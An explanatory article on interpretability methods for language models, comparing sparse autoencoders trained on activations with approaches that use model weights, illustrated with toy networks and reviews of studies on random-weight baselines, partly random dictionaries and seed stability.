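# Using model weights to find features: alternatives to sparse autoencoders trained on activations

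## What does a sparse autoencoder look at, and what does it leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it turns an input into an output. Some of these numbers are weights, also called parameters, which are set during training and then determine what the network computes on any input. The rest are activations, which the network produces inside its layers as it processes a particular input, and which change with the input.

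Most work on interpreting language models has started from their activations. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network that learns to reconstruct the language model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the entries one by one, and many respond to something recognisable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an entry in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Critics argue that a good description of the activations can still leave out how the weights act on them. Several newer methods therefore use the weights, or the computation they carry out, to help find features.

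### Weights and activations

A network with four weights is enough to show the difference. It takes one number x and returns its absolute value. The first layer has two units, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1, and each applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer adds the two results, each with weight 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

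For the input 3, the hidden activations are (3, 0) and the output is 3. For the input −2, they are (0, 2) and the output is 2. The weights are the same in both runs.

Changing the last weight from 1 to −1 makes the network compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The middle activations stay the same for every input, so you couldn't tell from a record of them, however long, which of the two networks produced it. An SAE trained on those activations therefore can't distinguish the networks either.

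### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream, and each layer works by adding something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

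$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

So the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It has the same shape as the toy network above, only much larger:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

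Here σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the b's are learned constants. The input matrix W₁ has one row for each neuron, and a neuron's activation depends on how well the stream lines up with its row. The output matrix W₂ has one column for each neuron, and the layer adds that column to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. In the usual shorthand, a neuron "reads" the direction in its row and "writes" the direction in its column. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use a gated MLP, which has a second input matrix and multiplies its result by the result from the first.

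Attention moves information between positions using several heads in parallel, each with four matrices. At each position, the query matrix produces a query vector and the key matrix produces a key vector. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much information the first position takes from the second. What it takes depends on the value matrix, and the output matrix turns the result into a vector that is added to the stream. After the last layer, an output vocabulary matrix, with one row per token, converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities.

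### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The standard explanation is superposition. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the features present. These directions need not line up with neurons. They also need not be at right angles to each other, so a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. If red is on one axis, blue is on the other, and (1, 1) stands for purple, then two dimensions hold three colours. But red and blue together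 would look the same as purple, so the scheme works well only if they rarely occur together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

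When feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The two directions further away register as negative numbers, which the ReLU removes. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so large layers have room for far more features. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. With more features than neurons, each neuron's axis has to overlap with several feature directions, which makes the neurons polysemantic.

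Superposition is less settled as an account of real language models than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features, and that methods like the SAE can return readable features even without superposition. A readable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored its information in superposition.

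### The autoencoder and its loss

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, the natural move is to try to recover the stock. An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector **x** from one chosen place in the model and computes a strength for each dictionary entry i:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i)$$

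Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions, each scaled by its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Many papers call the entries features. "Latent" is the safer word, since it leaves open whether an entry matches anything in the model. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

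$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|\,\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one, so it rewards accuracy. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to how much it adds, which favors explanations with few active latents. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild everything from dense mixtures that nobody could interpret. Minimizing the penalty alone would switch every latent off. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

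Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number stays the same under almost any small adjustment of the SAE, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't tell which adjustments would reduce it. Penalising the size of the latents' strengths avoids this problem but pushes them all too low, an effect known as shrinkage. Later designs keep the reconstruction term but avoid shrinkage in various ways. The top-k SAE, for instance, keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

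Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with the loss above on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE had the largest share of inactive latents, with about 65% never becoming active over a sample of ten million tokens.

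Every W in the loss is one of the SAE's matrices, not the target model's. The model's weights in the layers below the chosen place affect the SAE only through the vectors **x**, which also depend on the text. The weights in the layers above have no effect. If every later layer were replaced with random numbers, an SAE trained on the middle layer would come out the same, given the same text and random seed. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code.

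An SAE therefore finds features of the activations, meaning directions that describe the activation vectors efficiently. Features of the model would be the directions that the model's later computations use. The two sets of directions may coincide, but the SAE's loss doesn't require it, and a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that they often won't.

### Matching the output and matching the computation

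The target model's weights do come in afterwards, when researchers test a finished dictionary. A few measures recur. L0 is the average number of dictionary entries, or of weight parts, in use on one token. Ablation means removing or shrinking part of a network to see whether its output changes. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions,

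$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and is zero only when they agree. It is the more demanding check, since a model's predictions can shift among the wrong tokens while the probability of the right one stays put.

In the usual test, researchers replace the real activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions get. They often report the share of the loss recovered relative to a run in which they ablate the layer's activations, so the score depends on which ablation they use. Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0, the loss with reconstructions is 3.5, and ablation raises it to 8.0. The SAE has then recovered 90% of the gap. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE would score 75%.

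Even a perfect score would show only that the decomposition reproduces the original network's output, not that it does so by the same computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls matching the computation mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting, where different algorithms can put a list in the same order by quite different steps. Papers use "faithful" for both properties, which causes confusion.

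Olah's demonstration uses the absolute-value network, widened to handle many numbers at once, and replaces it with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. When trained on random data, the transcoder found almost exactly the ReLU pairs of the original. When one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent that responded to that input and produced the whole output by itself. The output was correct, and using one active latent instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty. But the original network has no special unit for that input, so the transcoder had memorised a case that the network had not. Olah presents this toy result as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar failure in another toy model, where the replacement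 turned a computation of several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the model's behaviour.

This criticism applies less to an ordinary SAE than to a transcoder, because an SAE makes no claim about how a layer computes anything. Olah notes that latents that explain the activations and make sense to a reader are a valid account of what the activations contain. The mistake is to treat that account as a description of the mechanism. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether their features captured the model's computations.

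Nobody knows the true mechanism outside toy models, so any check has to be indirect. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) propose a strict check for methods that split up the weights. Removing any combination of the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need, including the most damaging combination, should barely change the output. They distinguish this from "parameter faithfulness", which requires only that the parts add up to the original weights.

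### What a method can use besides one layer's activations

The Apollo post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, suggests giving the search for features more information about the network. A dictionary of activations can still be used, with added information about later layers. Gradients can provide this, because they measure how much the output would change if an activation moved slightly, and calculating them involves the later weights. Training the dictionary to preserve the model's final output also makes it depend on those weights. Another option is a transcoder, which uses both the input and the output of a layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

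A more radical option is to study the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For example, multiplying a neuron's output column by the output vocabulary matrix shows which tokens that neuron promotes. This is attractive because the weights contain everything the network can do. But there are many of them. With a stream of 4,096 numbers and 16,384 neurons, a single MLP input matrix has 67 million entries. The weights are also not unique, since doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. Olah adds that understanding weights requires context from the inputs, which determine when each nonlinearity switches on. A commenter on the Apollo post argues that no amount of knowledge about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B tells us anything about its safety until we know what A and B are.

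Such objections are a reason to use weights and data together. Parameter decomposition does this by writing the weights as a sum of simple parts and using text to learn which parts the model needs for each input. Braun and colleagues have applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

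## Why might activations alone give the wrong features?

An SAE's loss doesn't depend on later layers, so the SAE can learn directions that those layers never use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research, January 2025) extends this concern to any method that tries to explain a single layer's activations in isolation. Such methods include SAEs and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

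The post suggests different criteria for features of the activations and features of the model. The best features of the activations are those that let you describe the activations in the fewest bits. The best features of the model are those that give the simplest graph of the network's whole computation, where each node is a feature and each arrow shows that one feature helps to compute another. A simple graph has few arrows and separate clusters for separate jobs. Counting bits requires only one layer's activations, but drawing the graph requires knowledge of the other layers too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) similarly criticizes dictionary learning for decomposing activations rather than mechanisms.

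The argument relies on four invented examples, which can show that a method may go wrong but not how often it does in real language models.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, as input and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data happens to lie on one complicated curve. The network's activations will also trace out a curve, because they are a transformed copy of the inputs. An SAE trained on those activations would probably use latents to represent stretches of that curve, and someone interpreting those latents could conclude that the network had learned a relationship that plays no part in its computation.

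Real data contain far more relationships than a finite network could use, and many of them will leave traces in the activations whether or not a later layer uses them. The Apollo post concludes that completely explaining a network's activations may be harder than explaining the network itself.

Data can also hide a distinction that the network makes. Suppose a layer writes direction **u** for one property and **v** for another, and the two properties always occur together at the same strength. The activations then contain these directions only as the sum **u** + **v**. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. If a later layer reads **u** and ignores **v**, you can learn this from its weights but not from the activations it receives.

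One critic of the post thought the problem with ignored patterns looked fixable by measuring how much each latent affects the output and adjusting the dictionary accordingly. The writers replied that this uses information about the later layers, which is what they were asking for. The critic had taken "activation space" to include methods that span several layers, so part of the disagreement was about what the term meant. But spanning several layers doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an MLP merely rotates the (x, y) plane, a transcoder trained on the vectors before and after it can still find pieces of the curve.

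### One curve, several ways to cut it up

A network may store a continuously varying quantity along a curve. In the Apollo post's example, the curve winds through a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate it well by giving each latent a short segment, so that only a few are active at any point. But suppose the later layers use 100 unevenly spread directions, with 80 of them covering one crucial tenth of the curve. An SAE with evenly spaced latents would have only 50 in that tenth and 450 on the rest, where the later layers use only 20 directions. Few latents would match any of the network's directions, and the activations don't show which parts of the curve matter to the later layers.

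Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a real curve of this sort. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In a learned dictionary of 10 million features, ten respond to successive, overlapping stretches of this curve, with two or three active at a time. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

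Ten features describe the count well, but it's less clear that the later computation uses those ten features. The model has to compare the count with the line width. Certain attention heads do this through their query and key matrices, which rotate the curve for the count until it lines up, at some offset, with a similar curve for the width. The match is strongest when the number of characters remaining falls in a particular range. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the curve simpler when they could work out its shape, and they call the many extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

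This partly supports the Apollo example and partly undermines it. The example assumes that the network has its own dictionary, which the SAE's dictionary fails to match. But a rotation moves every point on the curve in the same way, and gives no particular set of segments a special status. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Two SAEs can learn different latents without either being wrong, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. They add that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must have preserved the curve in some form. But researchers may not notice the curve. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and a researcher who found one latent for Tuesday and another for Friday could easily miss the circle.

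### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, and an object's activation is the sum of its two features' directions, such as "red" and "square" for a red square. An SAE with four latents could rebuild every activation exactly using either one latent per property, with two active for each object, or one latent per combination, with only one active.

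The error is zero either way, so the sparsity penalty determines which latents the SAE learns. Ignoring λ and the decoder's constant term, the penalty for separate "red" and "square" latents is 1 + 1 = 2. The combined latent for a red square adds a single vector of length √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. The SAE will therefore learn the combinations, and changing λ won't reverse this. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same fault with a latent for red triangles, which can match the reconstruction of separate latents at a lower L0.

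A designer could build a preference for separate properties into the SAE, but the Apollo post calls this cheating because the designer would have to know beforehand that the model treats them separately. Better knowledge of how networks arrange their features might justify the choice, but researchers usually plan to gain that knowledge by decomposing the activations first.

An SAE doesn't always learn combinations instead of separate properties. The post's writers gave a counterexample in the discussion below it, in which several features of each kind are active at once. With three colours and three shapes present, nine latents would be active if each pair had its own, against six for the separate properties, and a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate ones. Dictionary size also matters. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents separately and 100 in combination, so only a large dictionary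 has room for all the combinations.

The paper's argument still holds, because the model may not use the sparser description. Later layers might work with red squares as such, in which case an SAE that had learned separate colours and shapes would be the one that is wrong.

Another commenter objected that you could discover the structure without looking at later layers, since the activations split into a colour part and a shape part. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some reason to expect such splits, because it predicts that transformers will store conditionally independent parts of the process behind their data in subspaces at right angles to each other. But even a perfect split wouldn't show that later layers use colour and shape separately. A neuron that computes ReLU(red + square − 1) is active for only one of the four objects, the red square, so a network can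 store the two properties separately and then treat one combination of them as a single feature.

### Squaring a number with three neurons

The remaining example concerns by-products. A network often needs several neurons to build one useful quantity, and on the way these neurons produce other variation that no later layer reads. The Apollo post describes ten neurons that approximate x². Three are enough to follow the arithmetic:

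$$\mathbf{a}(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)\big), \qquad y = a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3$$

| x | Activations | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The rest of the network receives only y, so the only direction that matters in this three-dimensional space is the direction of the output weights, (1, 2, 2). Adding a vector at right angles to it, such as (2, −1, 0), to the activations leaves y unchanged.

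PCA on the four activation vectors doesn't find this direction. Their main axis of variation is roughly (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which accounts for 95% of the variance. The vector (1, 2, 2) has length 3, so the cosine of the angle between the two is

$$\frac{0.78 \times 1 + 0.57 \times 2 + 0.26 \times 2}{3} \approx 0.81$$

and the angle is about 36 degrees. Measured along the main axis, the four activation vectors come out at 0, 0.78, 2.13 and 3.74, which is about halfway between a straight line and a square.

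An SAE does no better. With three latents, it can reconstruct all four vectors exactly with at most one latent active at a time, using the directions (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). If we again leave out the decoder's constant term, no exact reconstruction has a lower penalty. The latents would be easy to interpret, since each responds to just one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. But their directions are 71, 53 and 37 degrees from the one that the output weights read, and none of them represents x².

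As with the absolute-value network, changing the output weights would not change the activations. With output weights (1, −2, 2), the same three neurons compute whether x is odd.

### 80,000 functions in one layer

In a network this small, you would look at the output weights, but that is much harder in the larger version in the Apollo post. There, an MLP layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function takes one number as input and needs ten neurons, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace of the layer's activations, in which perhaps only one direction carries the result and the other nine are by-products. These subspaces have to overlap, and so do the results in the residual stream, which has one dimension for every eight functions. The scheme can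 work only if few functions are in use at once.

An SAE trained on this layer's activations cannot distinguish the useful directions from the by-products. The by-products would often look meaningful, because they vary mainly when their function is in use, so the texts that activate them most strongly will have something in common. A researcher could get a dictionary of latents that almost make sense, and discover the problem only after finding that the latents interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

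The critic who had called the problem of ignored patterns fixable replied that five or ten latents that activate whenever the network squares something are untidy but not false, and that a researcher could still find x² further on in the network with a transcoder. The post's writers expected an ordinary transcoder to struggle, because it would have to combine many latents to form x², but conceded that it could probably be done. The critic also tentatively doubted that by-products crowd out the useful latents in real dictionaries, a question that toy examples can't settle.

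### Can steering tell the difference?

Researchers can check a latent by steering: pushing the model's activations along the latent's direction and watching how the output changes. One commenter thought this was enough to show whether the model uses a feature. The post's writers agreed that steering gives some evidence, but asked how you would tell a true feature of the model from a direction that is only close to one.

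The three-neuron network illustrates their worry. A push of length 1 along the correct direction, (1, 2, 2), raises y by 3, compared with 2.44 along the main PCA axis and 2.41 along the SAE's latent for x = 3. All three effects are strong, so steering would seem to confirm every one of the directions. The correct one has the largest effect, but you would see that only if you had thought of trying it. Gradients avoid this guesswork because the gradient of y with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) at every x. In the squaring example, one commenter recovered the right direction by running PCA on gradients.

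*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can have the intended effect for the wrong reason. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in practice, although a value of 1 would make the later layers produce French. The direction (1, 1) separates the two languages, because the sum of the two numbers is 1 for French and −1 for English. Moving an English sentence from (−1, 0) along this direction until its sum matches that of a French sentence puts it at (0, 1), and the model switches to French. In ordinary use, however, the later layers get no information about the language from this direction, because they don't read the first number and the second is always 0. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the intervention that the model uses this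 direction to keep track of the language.

A failed test can also mislead. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a latent covers one patch of a curve, pushing activations along that latent moves them off the curve, so a weak or erratic effect doesn't show that the model ignores the curve. Testing latents one at a time can also miss how they interact. An SAE's decoder adds its latents together, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes that later computation can make their effects reinforce or suppress each other. For example, if "red" and "square" both start at zero, adding either one alone leaves the neuron that computes ReLU(red + square − 1) off, but adding both turns it on.

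### Does it matter which description you get?

The critic who defended the untidy latents in the squaring example also thought the curve and the coloured shapes were less of a problem for SAEs than the post suggested, because in both cases the SAE finds the right underlying features and only divides them up differently from the model. Studying a computation at several levels of detail can be useful, and a researcher might be able to infer the model's own division from what the later layers do.

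The post's writers answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which describe the activations with no reconstruction error and can be combined to give every feature of the model. If you may work out the right combinations afterwards by studying the later layers, you could start from the neurons and skip the SAE. The writers think that finding those combinations is the whole job of a decomposition.

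The critic agreed that this was a fair point but still thought a readable list of concepts was very valuable. If an SAE finds "red square" where the model uses "red" and "square", a researcher still learns what the model represents, far more easily than from raw neurons. The researcher can also still trace the effects on later layers, because red squares and red circles together make up all the red things. On this view, the choice between the two descriptions hardly matters, because a network doesn't work in human concepts and any description of it in words is a translation.

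A list of concepts seems adequate for someone who only wants to know whether a model represents a certain concept, but it helps less with predicting what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a dictionary of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles has no entry for a red triangle, but a later layer that reads colour separately would still respond to the red. The Apollo post raises concerns even about using such latents for monitoring, because a latent without a clean causal link to the model's computation could mislead whoever relies on it.

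Training an SAE first and correcting it later, as most of the field has done, makes sense if merging some latents and discarding others would turn the features of the activations into those of the model. If the right decomposition depends closely on what the later layers do, correcting the SAE would amount to starting again. The four examples don't settle which of these is true of language models. When a commenter suggested that the post contained no conclusive argument, its writers agreed and said that this was why the title has "may be doomed" and not "is doomed".

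### What the weights would settle

Some of the examples become easy once you can see the weights. In the network that receives x and y, no step of the calculation uses the curve. In the three-neuron network, the output weights are the direction you were looking for. For colour and shape, you could check whether later neurons respond to red regardless of shape, or only to red squares. But you would need to know which directions represent red and square, and you would normally learn that from data.

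The layer with 80,000 functions is harder to interpret. Its output matrix has 400 million entries but only 10,000 rows, too few to give each function its own. The weights contain the information in superposition, so someone has to separate it before reading it. With curves, the weights can fail to identify features at all. They may show a rotation, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but if the later layers treat every part of a curve alike, there is no correct way to divide the curve into features.

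Weights are also ambiguous. For example, an attention head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so many different pairs give the same network. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) concludes that this freedom obscures the features a network computes with, both in its weights and in its activations.

One commenter also objected that weights mean little to someone who doesn't know the inputs, and that identical weights might be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. The squaring network is an example of this dependence on inputs. Its weights define a bent line with slopes of 1, 3 and then 5. The line matches x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, but for an input of 10 the network returns 44 instead of 100. You can call it a squaring network only if you know which inputs it will receive, and you can't learn from the weights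 whether x is a price or a distance. Another commenter mostly agreed, but expected the weights to be the right place to look for general ways of solving problems, which shouldn't depend on particular examples and may matter more for safety than any list of features.

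## Do trained sparse autoencoders show these faults?

The Apollo post's examples are invented, but several research groups have since looked for such faults in trained SAEs. Some of their results are relevant to the model's weights, while others concern only how SAEs learn and would also hold for data that didn't come from a neural network.

### Models with random weights

An SAE that finds features of the model should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model and of several randomized versions. One version replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the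 trained token vectors and randomized everything else. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They then used a language model to score a sample of 100 latents from each SAE. The model read passages that activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

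A random network can score well because it preserves the structure of its input. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, **f**₁ + **f**₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives W**f**₁ + W**f**₂, which is also a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random MLPs make such structure sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains their main result.

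Commenters in an online thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accepted the result but thought the scoring method partly explained it. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to explain, and SAEs trained on random models have many of them. Heap and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect of more abstract features, while latents in the randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

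This experiment is relevant to the weights because it shows that a latent can score high for interpretability from patterns in the text alone, so a high score is not evidence that the model learned the feature. But the wider range of tokens in trained models shows that SAEs also pick up something learned in training, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

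In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the encoder. A second fixed the encoder at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. A third let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

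The table gives their results for one SAE design, trained on activations from halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 160 latents active per token. The probing test measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing test checks whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

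| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly fixed decoder also scored close to the fully trained SAE on automatic explanations, at 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is a little too strong. Different baselines came closest in probing and in editing. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

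The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A vector of length 1 whose cosine with its starting direction is 0.8 has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that direction, and training can point this component anywhere. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which cuts the free component to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so a small amount of learning is enough to do well on this test.

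Part of the problem is that the tests are noisy. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) ran standard benchmarks five times on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the single-latent probing test, a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs could be noise, and the gap between the trained SAE and the fixed decoder is smaller than that. On two other benchmarks, an SAE's score could fall as it trained longer.

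The model's weights were the same for every row of the table, so none of this is evidence about them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

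When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

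Earlier artificial tests had better results, but they typically used dictionaries only about twice the number of dimensions, compared with 32 times here. The top-k SAE's advantage also disappeared on Gemma's activations, where partly random versions of it were competitive.

Since no network produced these activations, the failure is one of SAE training in general. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well with a mostly wrong dictionary, even when the data are sparse sums of directions. It also shows that a feature rare in the training text is likely to be missing from the dictionary, however much the model relies on it when it occurs.

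### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the model's own list of features, two runs with different seeds should end up with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

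Only 30% of latents met this standard in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on a small Pythia model. In a typical one of nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single training run misses some interpretable latents. The overlap between SAEs fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

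Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did far more damage.

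The unstable latents rarely matched individually across runs, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. This resembles the earlier example of a curve that an SAE can cut into segments in many equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data by placing 20 features in a plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently from run to run. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

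The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the SAE's design. With the older loss, which penalizes the latents' strengths, only 0.3% of latents were unstable. But that SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with about the same number of active latents. More training helped the top-k SAE only up to a point, and about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

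The model's weights and the text were the same in every run, so the disagreement comes from SAE training. Because the runs disagree, you can't treat one dictionary as the model's complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating each dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the role of the weights by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something the model learned in training, which explanation scores can fail to detect.

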